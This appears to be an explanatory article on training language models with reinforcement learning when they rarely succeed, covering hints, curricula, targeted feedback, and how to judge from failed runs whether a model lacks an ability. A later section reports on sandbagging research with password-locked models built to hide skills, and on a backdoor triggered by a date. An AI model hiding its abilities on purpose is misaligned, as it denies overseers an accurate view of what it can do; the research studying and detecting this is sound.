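Qu and colleagues call a problem hard for a model if the model's pass@k on it is close to zero at a large enough $k$. In practice, they collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts, with up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt.

The untrained model could solve at least some of these problems. When the researchers evaluated it on them again, it succeeded in 0.57 per cent of attempts.

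The researchers tried three remedies that don't require a solution to the problem before turning to hints. An entropy bonus, combined with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, sent entropy out of control early in the run. The share of problems with at least one success in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training.

Loosening the upper limit on update size had much the same result, although it had prevented entropy collapse in Jin and colleagues' runs. Qu and colleagues think this is because successes on hard problems contain many tokens to which the model gives low probability. A looser limit lets some of these tokens gain a lot of probability at once, particularly words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which many different lines of reasoning could follow. A single update is too small to teach the rest of the successful answer, so the model gives less probability to its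 usual choices without having learned better ones.

They also rewarded the model for pass@k instead of single-attempt success, and results got worse as $k$ increased. If every rollout fails, this objective gives no signal either. If one succeeds, the failures share some of the credit, to encourage variety. With eight rollouts, one success and $k = 4$, each failure receives 43 per cent as much reward as the success. Sharing credit can keep a model from settling too early on one way of solving a problem, but it weakens the contrast between right and wrong answers when right ones are scarce.

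### Solution prefixes

*Privileged on-policy exploration*, or POPE, did help. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues tried beginnings of a human solution at evenly spaced lengths and kept the shortest one from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a beginning of random length, shorter than a quarter of the solution. They instructed the model to study this partial solution and continue from it. They then trained the model with GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. The model trained only on what it wrote itself, not on the text of the hint.

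The table shows results without hints. The hard set has 256 problems. HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students, is usually harder than AIME.

| Training | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
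| Imitation of full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Imitation of hints plus the model's own endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems, with hints | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy problems, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

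Ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems worked surprisingly well, raising single-attempt success from 0.6 to 13.6 per cent. Hints added only 2 points to that, but they made more difference to how many problems the model could solve at all. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with hints solved about 25 more of the 256 problems than it did after ordinary training. It had trained on these problems, so it may have memorised some answers. The gain on HMMT, from 31.0 to 37.8 per cent, is better evidence of a more general skill. On AIME, adding easy problems helped more than adding hints.

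Imitating the same human solutions was much worse than not using them. Qu and colleagues found that fine-tuning long enough to fit the solutions closely made the model memorise them, leaving too little variety for later reinforcement learning. Stopping earlier left the model unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one. Fine-tuning did less damage when the model finished the solutions itself, but reinforcement learning from that starting point solved barely more of the hard problems than ordinary training did. The researchers also tried an existing method for mixing human solutions into the rollouts, but could not get it to train stably.

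A model's failure to learn from human solutions is weak evidence that a problem is beyond it, since the same model learned far more without them. These results don't show that imitation fails in general, because training on a stronger model's full reasoning had worked well on MATH-Beyond.

Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a hint helps when there is no hint because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps. In a hinted rollout, the model may restate the hint in its own words or return to the original problem and start again. It then practises finishing the solution from points it could plausibly reach without the hint.

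To test this, they told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the hint. It solved more problems with hints than before, but fewer without them, as their explanation predicts. They accept that hints may not be enough when a model lacks knowledge the problem requires.

### When easier problems get in the way

Qu and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of hard problems and easy ones that it solved about 30 per cent of the time. Performance on the hard problems improved faster at first, but soon levelled off below the result of training on hard problems alone. Problems that the model solved about 60 per cent of the time helped even less. With about 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, single-attempt success on the hard set fell to 2.2 per cent. The model still solved a quarter of the hard problems when given 16 attempts, so its reliability had declined more than the range of problems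 it could solve.

The researchers attribute this to *ray interference*, a term from a 2019 study by Schaul and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on several tasks tends to improve those that already earn rewards, and because all the tasks share one set of weights, this can hold back the others. If a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of solving a problem, the gradient of the success rate $p$ with respect to that number is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at a success rate of 30 per cent and 0.005 at 0.5 per cent. The easier problem therefore influences the weights about 42 times as strongly, and its influence stays larger until the model has nearly mastered it.

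A smaller experiment trained the model on one hard problem and one easy one. When the easy problem was worded very differently, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on the hard one alone. With a similar easy problem, learning was slightly faster according to the paper's main text but much slower according to a figure caption.

On the star graphs, easier tasks got learning started. The main reason for the difference is probably that the star-graph tasks have more in common. Every star graph requires the same procedure, so a graph with shorter branches gives practice in part of the harder task, whereas two competition problems may require different ideas. Qu and colleagues measured similarity from the text of the problems, which may be a poor guide to whether the solutions share any steps. Even among the DELTA puzzles, one family of easier puzzles helped and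 another of similar difficulty did not.

The two models also differed in how often they already solved the hard problems. The star-graph model earned no reward on the ten-branch graphs, so easier graphs could not slow its progress there. Qwen3-4B-Instruct already solved its easy problems fairly often and occasionally solved the hard ones. The easy problems may have taught it little new while interfering with those rare successes.

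The training budget may explain some of the conflict. If all the mixtures trained for the same 1,000 steps, adding 1,000 easy problems left the hard ones with only a fifth of the rollouts. But adding hinted copies reduced the share of unhinted hard problems further, to about 17 per cent, and success on them still rose to 14.0 per cent, so less practice can't be the whole explanation. A longer run might have got past the plateau, as Huang and colleagues' theory predicts for mixtures with a large gap in difficulty.

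A developer has good reason to try easier tasks when the model earns no reward on the hard task and the easier tasks clearly contain the steps of the hard one. The reason is weaker when the problems are varied and the model already has a few successes on them.

### The gap between hinted and unhinted prompts

Training with hints can reward behaviour that fails once the hints are removed. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses between a shortcut, which always works with the hint and never without it, and a sound method that works equally often either way. Training on hinted prompts favours the shortcut.

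The researchers used the beginnings of reference solutions as hints, in five lengths from 20 to 100 per cent of the solution. For each training problem, they chose the shortest hint that produced a success in eight attempts. On hard problems from MATH, the average reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 0.091 without a hint to 0.790 with the full solution, though the 0.790 mostly measures how well the model can restate a solution it has been given. The problems behind the 0.091 seem to include easier ones than the training set, which consisted of 595 problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts and on which its success rate was 0.7 per cent.

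Their correction changes how much each hinted answer counts. If $x$ is the original prompt and $g(x)$ the prompt with the hint, an answer $y$ gets the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid g(x))}.$$

An answer that the hint made much more likely gets little weight. If the success rate is $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it, the average weight is $p/q$ for successes and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ for failures. For example, when a hint raises the success rate from 1 to 50 per cent, successes get an average weight of 0.02 and failures get 1.98.

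This removes the incentive to rely on the hint, but also much of the hint's benefit. On average, the weighted successes and failures together give exactly the ordinary policy gradient for the unhinted prompt, which is tiny when $p$ is tiny. An exact correction therefore makes successes easier to sample without making the model learn more from them on average. In practice, Agrawal and colleagues apply the correction to each token separately, so an answer that needed the hint at only a few tokens keeps most of its credit at the other tokens.

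After training with the corrected method, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 6.2 per cent of the hard problems in a single attempt without hints, compared with 1.0 per cent after ordinary GRPO. The researchers' own version of POPE, which has no correction, did about as well, at 6.8 per cent. On three other sets of problems, the corrected method averaged 31.7 per cent, POPE 30.3 and ordinary GRPO 27.8.

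The correction's drawback is clearer in smaller models. A model with 3 billion weights solved 1.3 per cent of the hard training problems when trained with the corrected method, and 6.1 per cent when trained with POPE. The corrected method still had the higher average on the other sets, 25.2 per cent against 24.0 per cent. Two other hint methods, which lack the correction, each scored below ordinary GRPO on these sets in at least one of the smaller models. Each result comes from a single run, so the results only suggest that small models have more trouble carrying skills over from hinted prompts.

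The researchers also tried updating the model on the hinted answers as if it had written them without a hint, without correcting for the difference. The mismatch accumulated during training, and the reward collapsed.

### Hints only after failure

Phan and colleagues train on a few hinted answers as if the model had written them unaided, but give them a small weight. The model always tries a problem without help first. If all its attempts fail, it sees a little more of the reference solution the next time the problem comes up, and if any attempt succeeds, it sees a little less. The trainer uses the unhinted answers for ordinary reinforcement learning. It accepts a hinted answer only if that answer scores higher than every unhinted one, and then fine-tunes the model to produce it from the original prompt.

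The researchers tested this in a simulation with a simple policy instead of a language model. Each problem required a short sequence of decisions. Each hard problem contained four difficult decisions, drawn from eight types that recurred across problems, and the policy began with no preference for the right choice. To imitate imperfect guidance, they made the reference solutions always wrong on three of the eight types.

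Ordinary GRPO reached 99.1 per cent accuracy on new easy problems and 0 per cent on hard ones. The method with adaptive hints reached 99.5 per cent on hard problems, although it accepted an average of only 7.4 hinted answers per run. These few were enough because each one trained the model to make decisions that many other problems also required. If the problems had little in common, so few hinted answers would probably help much less.

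Three other methods in the simulation failed. Imitating the flawed reference solutions gave 12.8 per cent accuracy on hard problems, about what one would expect if the policy copied the errors, because between 7 and 15 per cent of random sets of four decisions would avoid all three flawed types. Accepting hinted answers without checking that they were better had nearly the same result. When the policy could always see the full solution during training, it learned to copy the final answer, and its accuracy without the solution fell to the chance level of 1 per cent.

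The same shortcut appeared in a real model that answered mathematics questions about images. When the full hint was always present, the model quickly earned high rewards with answers only a few tokens long, but it did poorly on problems without hints.

Phan and colleagues also analyse a simplified case with one right and one wrong answer. Ordinary GRPO must first sample a success, so its expected training time grows at least in proportion to $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the initial success rate. With hints, each accepted answer raises the log-odds of the right answer by at least a fixed amount, so expected training time grows no faster than $\log(1/p_0)$. If $p_0$ falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the lower bound for GRPO rises a thousandfold, while the upper bound with hints roughly doubles. The proof assumes that a strong enough hint has a fixed minimum chance of producing a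 success.

In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method averaged 26.8 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7 for GRPO and 21.8 for the best earlier method. These averages don't measure how many zero-success problems it solved. The check on accepted answers covers only the result, not the reasoning. One accepted answer reached the correct number, 36, partly through an irrelevant argument about perfect numbers.

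### Feedback for agents

An agent may take dozens of turns before it earns a reward, so a hint at the start may be far from the point where it goes wrong. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Frans, Rush and colleagues put the help next to the mistake. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve programming tasks, and also wanted it to meet seven style criteria for its messages, such as including a table.

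When a turn fails a criterion, the trainer inserts short feedback just before that turn. The same model, with the feedback in its context, serves as the teacher. The trainer compares the probabilities the model gives every possible next token with and without the feedback, and moves the probabilities without feedback towards those with it. It does this only on failed turns, and also uses ordinary rewards for the tasks and the criteria.

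The method can work even if no rollout satisfies the criterion, because the model can learn the behaviour one token at a time. The pull towards a desired token still weakens if the unaided model gives that token a very low probability.

After ordinary GRPO training, the model scored zero on three of the seven criteria. With targeted feedback, it met them in 85, 55 and 64 per cent of cases. It solved 33 per cent of the programming tasks with either method. Targeted feedback also taught the model to use a new option in a search tool, which it had never used before, even when the prompt included an example. In another experiment, the model learned to write a status report as a poem on every turn, which it never learned to do with GRPO.

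Weighting the feedback too heavily relative to the reward caused entropy to rise sharply, and performance on both programming and style then collapsed. Giving feedback on every turn, including successful ones, reduced performance on the programming tasks. Frans and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were mostly matters of style and format. Their results show that reinforcement learning can completely miss behaviour that a model readily produces when told how, but not that feedback can teach a model to solve harder programming problems.

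Feedback may also come from the task itself. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads error messages and other results from a failed attempt, identifies the turn where it went wrong and writes itself some advice. It then tries again from that turn. The trainer joins the original beginning to the new ending and removes the advice, so the agent learns to act well without it. The method uses no human solutions, and Shi and colleagues report relative improvements of 5 to 52 per cent over other methods on agent tasks and mathematics.

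Self-correction depends on feedback that helps the model find its mistake. Telling it only that its answer to a mathematics problem is incorrect does little to help it do that. When Agrawal and colleagues tried a self-correction version of their method, the success rate on the hard training problems stayed at 0.7 per cent, the same as with ordinary GRPO in that comparison. Hints from a frontier model raised it only to 0.8 per cent.

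### Choosing a remedy

The last column of the table is about tasks that people cannot do themselves, where there may be no solution to copy or reveal.

| Remedy | What it requires | How it fails | Does it work when no human can do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Complete, good answers that the model can imitate | The model memorises the answers or loses its own way of reasoning | Only if another model or a search program can supply answers |
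| Hints | Part of a solution or useful feedback, and a way to check the result | The hint is too weak to produce a success, or the model depends on it | Sometimes, if feedback from the task is enough for the model to correct itself |
| Curricula | Easier tasks that teach the steps of the hard one | The easier tasks are unrelated or the jump in difficulty is too large | Yes, if a program can check the answers |
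| Reward shaping | A measure of partial progress | The model learns a shortcut or stops improving at a partial solution | Yes, if the developer can measure progress without knowing the solution |

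## What success after help, and failure without it, say about the model

When a model fails a long training run and then succeeds after a hint or some easier tasks, the help may have revealed an ability the model already had, or it may have taught the ability. Anyone who took the failure as a sign that the model lacked the ability was wrong in the first case but right about the starting model in the second. Even then, the later success shows that the model could learn it.

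In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one by using a model's *accessible support*, the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creates one if it adds behaviours to the set. A higher score could come from either, whatever the training method.

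Whether training elicits an ability or creates it depends on how many attempts the model is allowed beforehand. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts at the HAS puzzles, so at that budget the later training counts as creating the ability. If a million attempts would have produced a few solutions, a developer with more computing power could call the same training elicitation. Four tests help to decide which description fits a particular case.

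### How much information the help contained

The password that unlocked Greenblatt and colleagues' models had nothing to do with programming, so the programming skill must already have been in the weights. Success after seeing a full reference solution doesn't show that a model already had the skill, because the model can succeed just by restating the solution.

A reward of 0 or 1 also carries information, but at most one bit. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the average is only about 0.011 bits per attempt. The easier star graphs came without solutions, but once the model solved about half of them, each attempt could provide nearly a full bit. A model can learn a good deal from thousands of such attempts.

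Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model absorbs during supervised fine-tuning. Just before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits it would need to encode the correct answer. This is large when the model finds the answer surprising. They add up these costs over $n$ examples and subtract what the finished model would need for $n$ new ones:

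$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 \pi_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}},$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights just before example $i$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average cost on new examples.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, so encoding each answer takes 2 bits, and both need only 0.1 bits per answer after 100 examples. The first reaches 0.1 bits after a single example, so its total is 11.9 bits and its excess description length is 1.9 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 1.05 bits per answer, which gives a total of 105 bits and an excess of 95. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed 50 times as much information.

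*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform at a comparable level. Donoway and colleagues add that a model that already has the skill absorbs steadily less information per example as the training set grows, whereas for a model without it the amount may rise at first. For instance, a model that has to learn many separate facts may generalise poorly until it has seen nearly all of them.

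Another way to limit the information is to let training change only a few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed as much as half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 per cent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. At 32 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph, which leaves little room for a new skill. But part of the gain may come from learning how to format an answer, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

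Their measure depends on the training algorithm, and they have developed it only for supervised fine-tuning. After a failed reinforcement learning run, a developer could still use it in a separate fine-tuning experiment, but would need correct answers to train on.

### How few examples sufficed

One demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that researchers had built to hide their abilities, and training on a single correct demonstration from the test task restored full performance in all of them.

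Inferring a hidden ability from quick improvement is harder. In the same study, a team had to judge under time pressure which of five models were hiding something. It classified one model correctly when it couldn't train them, and two when it could. An unusually large improvement after training was a somewhat useful sign, but it risked false alarms.

Quick learning may also mean that the task is easy. Redwood Research suggests that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Slow learning doesn't prove that a model lacked the skill, either. Password-locked models already had the skill to answer multiple-choice questions, but they still needed a few hundred demonstrations to show it.

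### Whether the skill goes beyond the help

Demonstrations of mathematics also unlocked programming in a password-locked model. A few solved mathematics problems can't teach a model to program, so this is strong evidence that the model already could. Greenblatt and colleagues also gave each subject its own password. Training on one subject still usually unlocked the others, although these locks were weaker and the results on MMLU varied by subject.

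Success on harder versions of the same task is weaker evidence about whether training taught the model a new skill. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a model trained on basic bouncing-ball programs solved 70 to 85 per cent of new basic problems, 50 to 75 per cent of easy ones, 15 to 50 per cent of medium ones and less than 10 per cent of hard ones. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely memorised answers, but its success rate could fall in this way whether it learned the skill in training or already had it.

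In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report a case that looks more like teaching. They trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, using made-up symbols for the logical operations so that it could not rely on simplifications it already knew. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to remove one logic gate at a time. Removing gates one by one would have exceeded the limit on answer length for the harder circuits, so the model had to combine several removals into one step, which no demonstration had shown.

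The fine-tuned model rarely solved these circuits even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing difficulty levels, with only 16 attempts per circuit. Every success included at least one valid combined step. On 7 of 9 circuits, the model also correctly applied the shortcut $X \lor (Y \oplus Y) \to X$, which drops a part that is always false. Training had neither demonstrated nor required this shortcut, and before GRPO the model had applied no shortcuts beyond those it had seen. The model seems to have learned a general operation during reinforcement learning, although it built it from steps it already knew.

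### Whether a model without the ability learns as fast

The most direct test is to give the same help to a similar model that lacks the presumed ability. *Primitives and Paths* does this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Each test problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G.

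Some copies of each model learned only F beforehand, while others learned F and G separately. Some of each kind then saw 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. All copies went through the same 150 GRPO updates, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table gives single-attempt success afterwards, averaged over three runs.

| Training before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
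|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 47.6% | 0% |
| F only, then 100 combined examples | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 45.2% | 97.9% | 31.1% |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 17.2% | 23.4% | 39.9% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 98.8% | 98.9% | 86.8% |

With 100 combined examples, the models that already had skill G learned the task to varying degrees, while those without it learned nothing, so the examples alone can't explain the success. With 300 examples, even the models without G made some progress, so enough examples can partly make up for a missing skill.

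The two Qwen models could perform both operations but never produced a complete solution, so training had nothing to reinforce. Gemma had also failed all 9,600 attempts on the test problems before GRPO, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If each of those six had just one success and the test problems were equally hard, there would be a 64 per cent chance of seeing no successes in 9,600 attempts. To check whether training will have anything to reinforce, a developer should therefore test the model on the training problems.

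Testing component skills separately can also mislead. The models first exposed to G in the 300 combined examples used it correctly in some full solutions but scored close to zero when asked to perform G alone.

Whether a model can perform the individual steps may matter less than whether it was trained on them in sequence. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on random chains of symbol replacements, some of which shortened the string. They compared two models whose training data contained shortening steps equally often, but with fewer of them in a row for one model. That model developed far fewer combined steps during reinforcement learning. In a related experiment, Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model multiplication beforehand cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

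It may be hard to find a model that matches an existing one but lacks the skill. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), which studies skills that developers have tried to remove, makes its own comparison models. It trains student models to imitate a teacher, starting from either random weights or a pretrained model, then retrains them to see how easily a skill such as Korean or multiplication returns. Quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had only suppressed the skill.

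The models in the star-graph and HAS experiments needed many thousands of attempts, which looks more like learning to combine existing skills than unlocking one that was already complete. But the experiments had no comparison model without the component skills, so it is hard to say how much of the full skill was there at the start.

### What a failed run does to the odds

If no remedy has worked, the failed run is the only evidence. Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh it. As an illustration, suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is capable of a task, and then sees 768,000 independent rollouts without a success. Suppose also that an incapable model always fails and a capable one succeeds with a fixed probability $p$ per rollout. The chance that the model is capable is then

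$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{no success}) = \frac{0.5\,(1-p)^{768{,}000}}{0.5\,(1-p)^{768{,}000} + 0.5}.$$

| Success rate if capable | Chance that a capable model never succeeds | Chance that the model is capable, after the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 in a million | 46% | 32% |
| 1 in ten million | 93% | 48% |

The same run can be close to conclusive or almost worthless, depending on the success rate that the developer has to assume for a capable model. The developer can't get that rate from the run, because any sufficiently low rate would also produce only failures. If the developer considers the three rates equally likely for a capable model, the probability that the model is capable is again about 32 per cent. The run has then nearly ruled out a rate of 1 in 100,000, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model is capable. A run ten times as long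 would leave the same problem at a lower rate, with a probability of 32 per cent if the assumed rate were 1 in 10 million.

The conclusion therefore depends on what "capable" means. If it means that the model does the task when asked, $p$ is high and even a short run of failures is enough to show that the model isn't capable. If it means that the model could do the task after a little training, $p$ has no minimum. For example, the password-locked models that wrote random tokens had a success rate of practically zero until they saw a few demonstrations. In this second sense, a run of failures might leave the estimated probability that the model is capable at almost exactly 50 per cent.

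The developer can look outside the run for evidence about the success rate. *Primitives and Paths* proposes a *handoff curve*, in which the model receives the first few steps of a correct solution and tries to finish it. If a model completes a ten-step task 20 per cent of the time when given the first nine steps, 4 per cent when given eight and 0.8 per cent when given seven, each step seems to succeed about one time in five. If that pattern holds back to the start, the model would complete the whole task about once in ten million attempts. The estimate is rough, because the early steps may be harder or easier than the late ones, but it would show the developer beforehand that a run of 768,000 rollouts could prove very little.

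The calculation also assumes that the prompt and checker work. If there were a 5 per cent chance that a fault in either would make every answer fail, the chance that the model is capable would be 4.8 per cent after the run, at a success rate of 1 in 100,000. That is about 100 times the chance calculated without allowing for a fault. Running a known correct answer through the checker is an easy way to reduce this doubt.

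### What makes a failed run more informative

A failed run is stronger evidence about the model if the model sometimes succeeded but did not improve. Training then had something to reinforce, so a lack of successes can't fully explain the failure. The slow-learning mathematics problems that Chen, He and Zhao studied are of this kind. One or two successes in a long run would be too few to support this reasoning.

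Failure is also stronger evidence that the model is incapable if several different remedies have failed. Suppose each would work on a capable model 60 per cent of the time. Starting again from 50 per cent, three independent failures would lower the chance that the model is capable to 6 per cent. But if all three remedies need a first success before they can work, they may fail together, and the chance would then fall only to 29 per cent, the same as after one failure. Most of the remedies that failed on the star graphs needed a first success.

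A developer can also measure the procedure's success rate, rather than assume it, by running the procedure on models with a known hidden ability. If it recovers the ability in 18 of 20 such models, a failure on a new model lowers the chance that the new model has the ability from 50 to about 9 per cent. If it recovers the ability in only 4 of 20, a failure lowers that chance only to 44 per cent. The test models must be about as hard to train as the new one for the comparison to be fair. If they already succeed occasionally, a reward-only procedure would look more reliable than it is on a model that never succeeds.

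Improvement on related tasks shows that the training code works and that the model can learn from rewards. This is stronger evidence about the hard task if the related tasks share its steps, because practising them should make a first success more likely. A developer who had prepared the model for HAS with COMPR puzzles but never tried REGEX might have blamed the model for the failure.

A report of a failed run should therefore disclose:

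- **Attempts and successes.** How many there were for each training task, before and during training. *RL Grokking Recipe* recommends tracking the initially unsolved tasks separately, because easier ones hide them in an average.
- **Limits on the attempts.** The sampling settings, the maximum answer length, how many answers it cut off, and which tasks the developer filtered out.
- **Checks on the scoring.** Whether the checker accepts known correct answers in the required format.
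- **Length and repetition.** How long training lasted, why it stopped, and how many random seeds the developer tried.
- **Remedies.** What else the developer tried, how much of a solution each remedy supplied, and whether it could work without a first success.
- **Comparisons.** Results on related tasks and on models with a known hidden ability, including how often those models succeeded before training.
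- **The claim itself.** What "incapable" means, and what success rate the developer would expect from a capable model.
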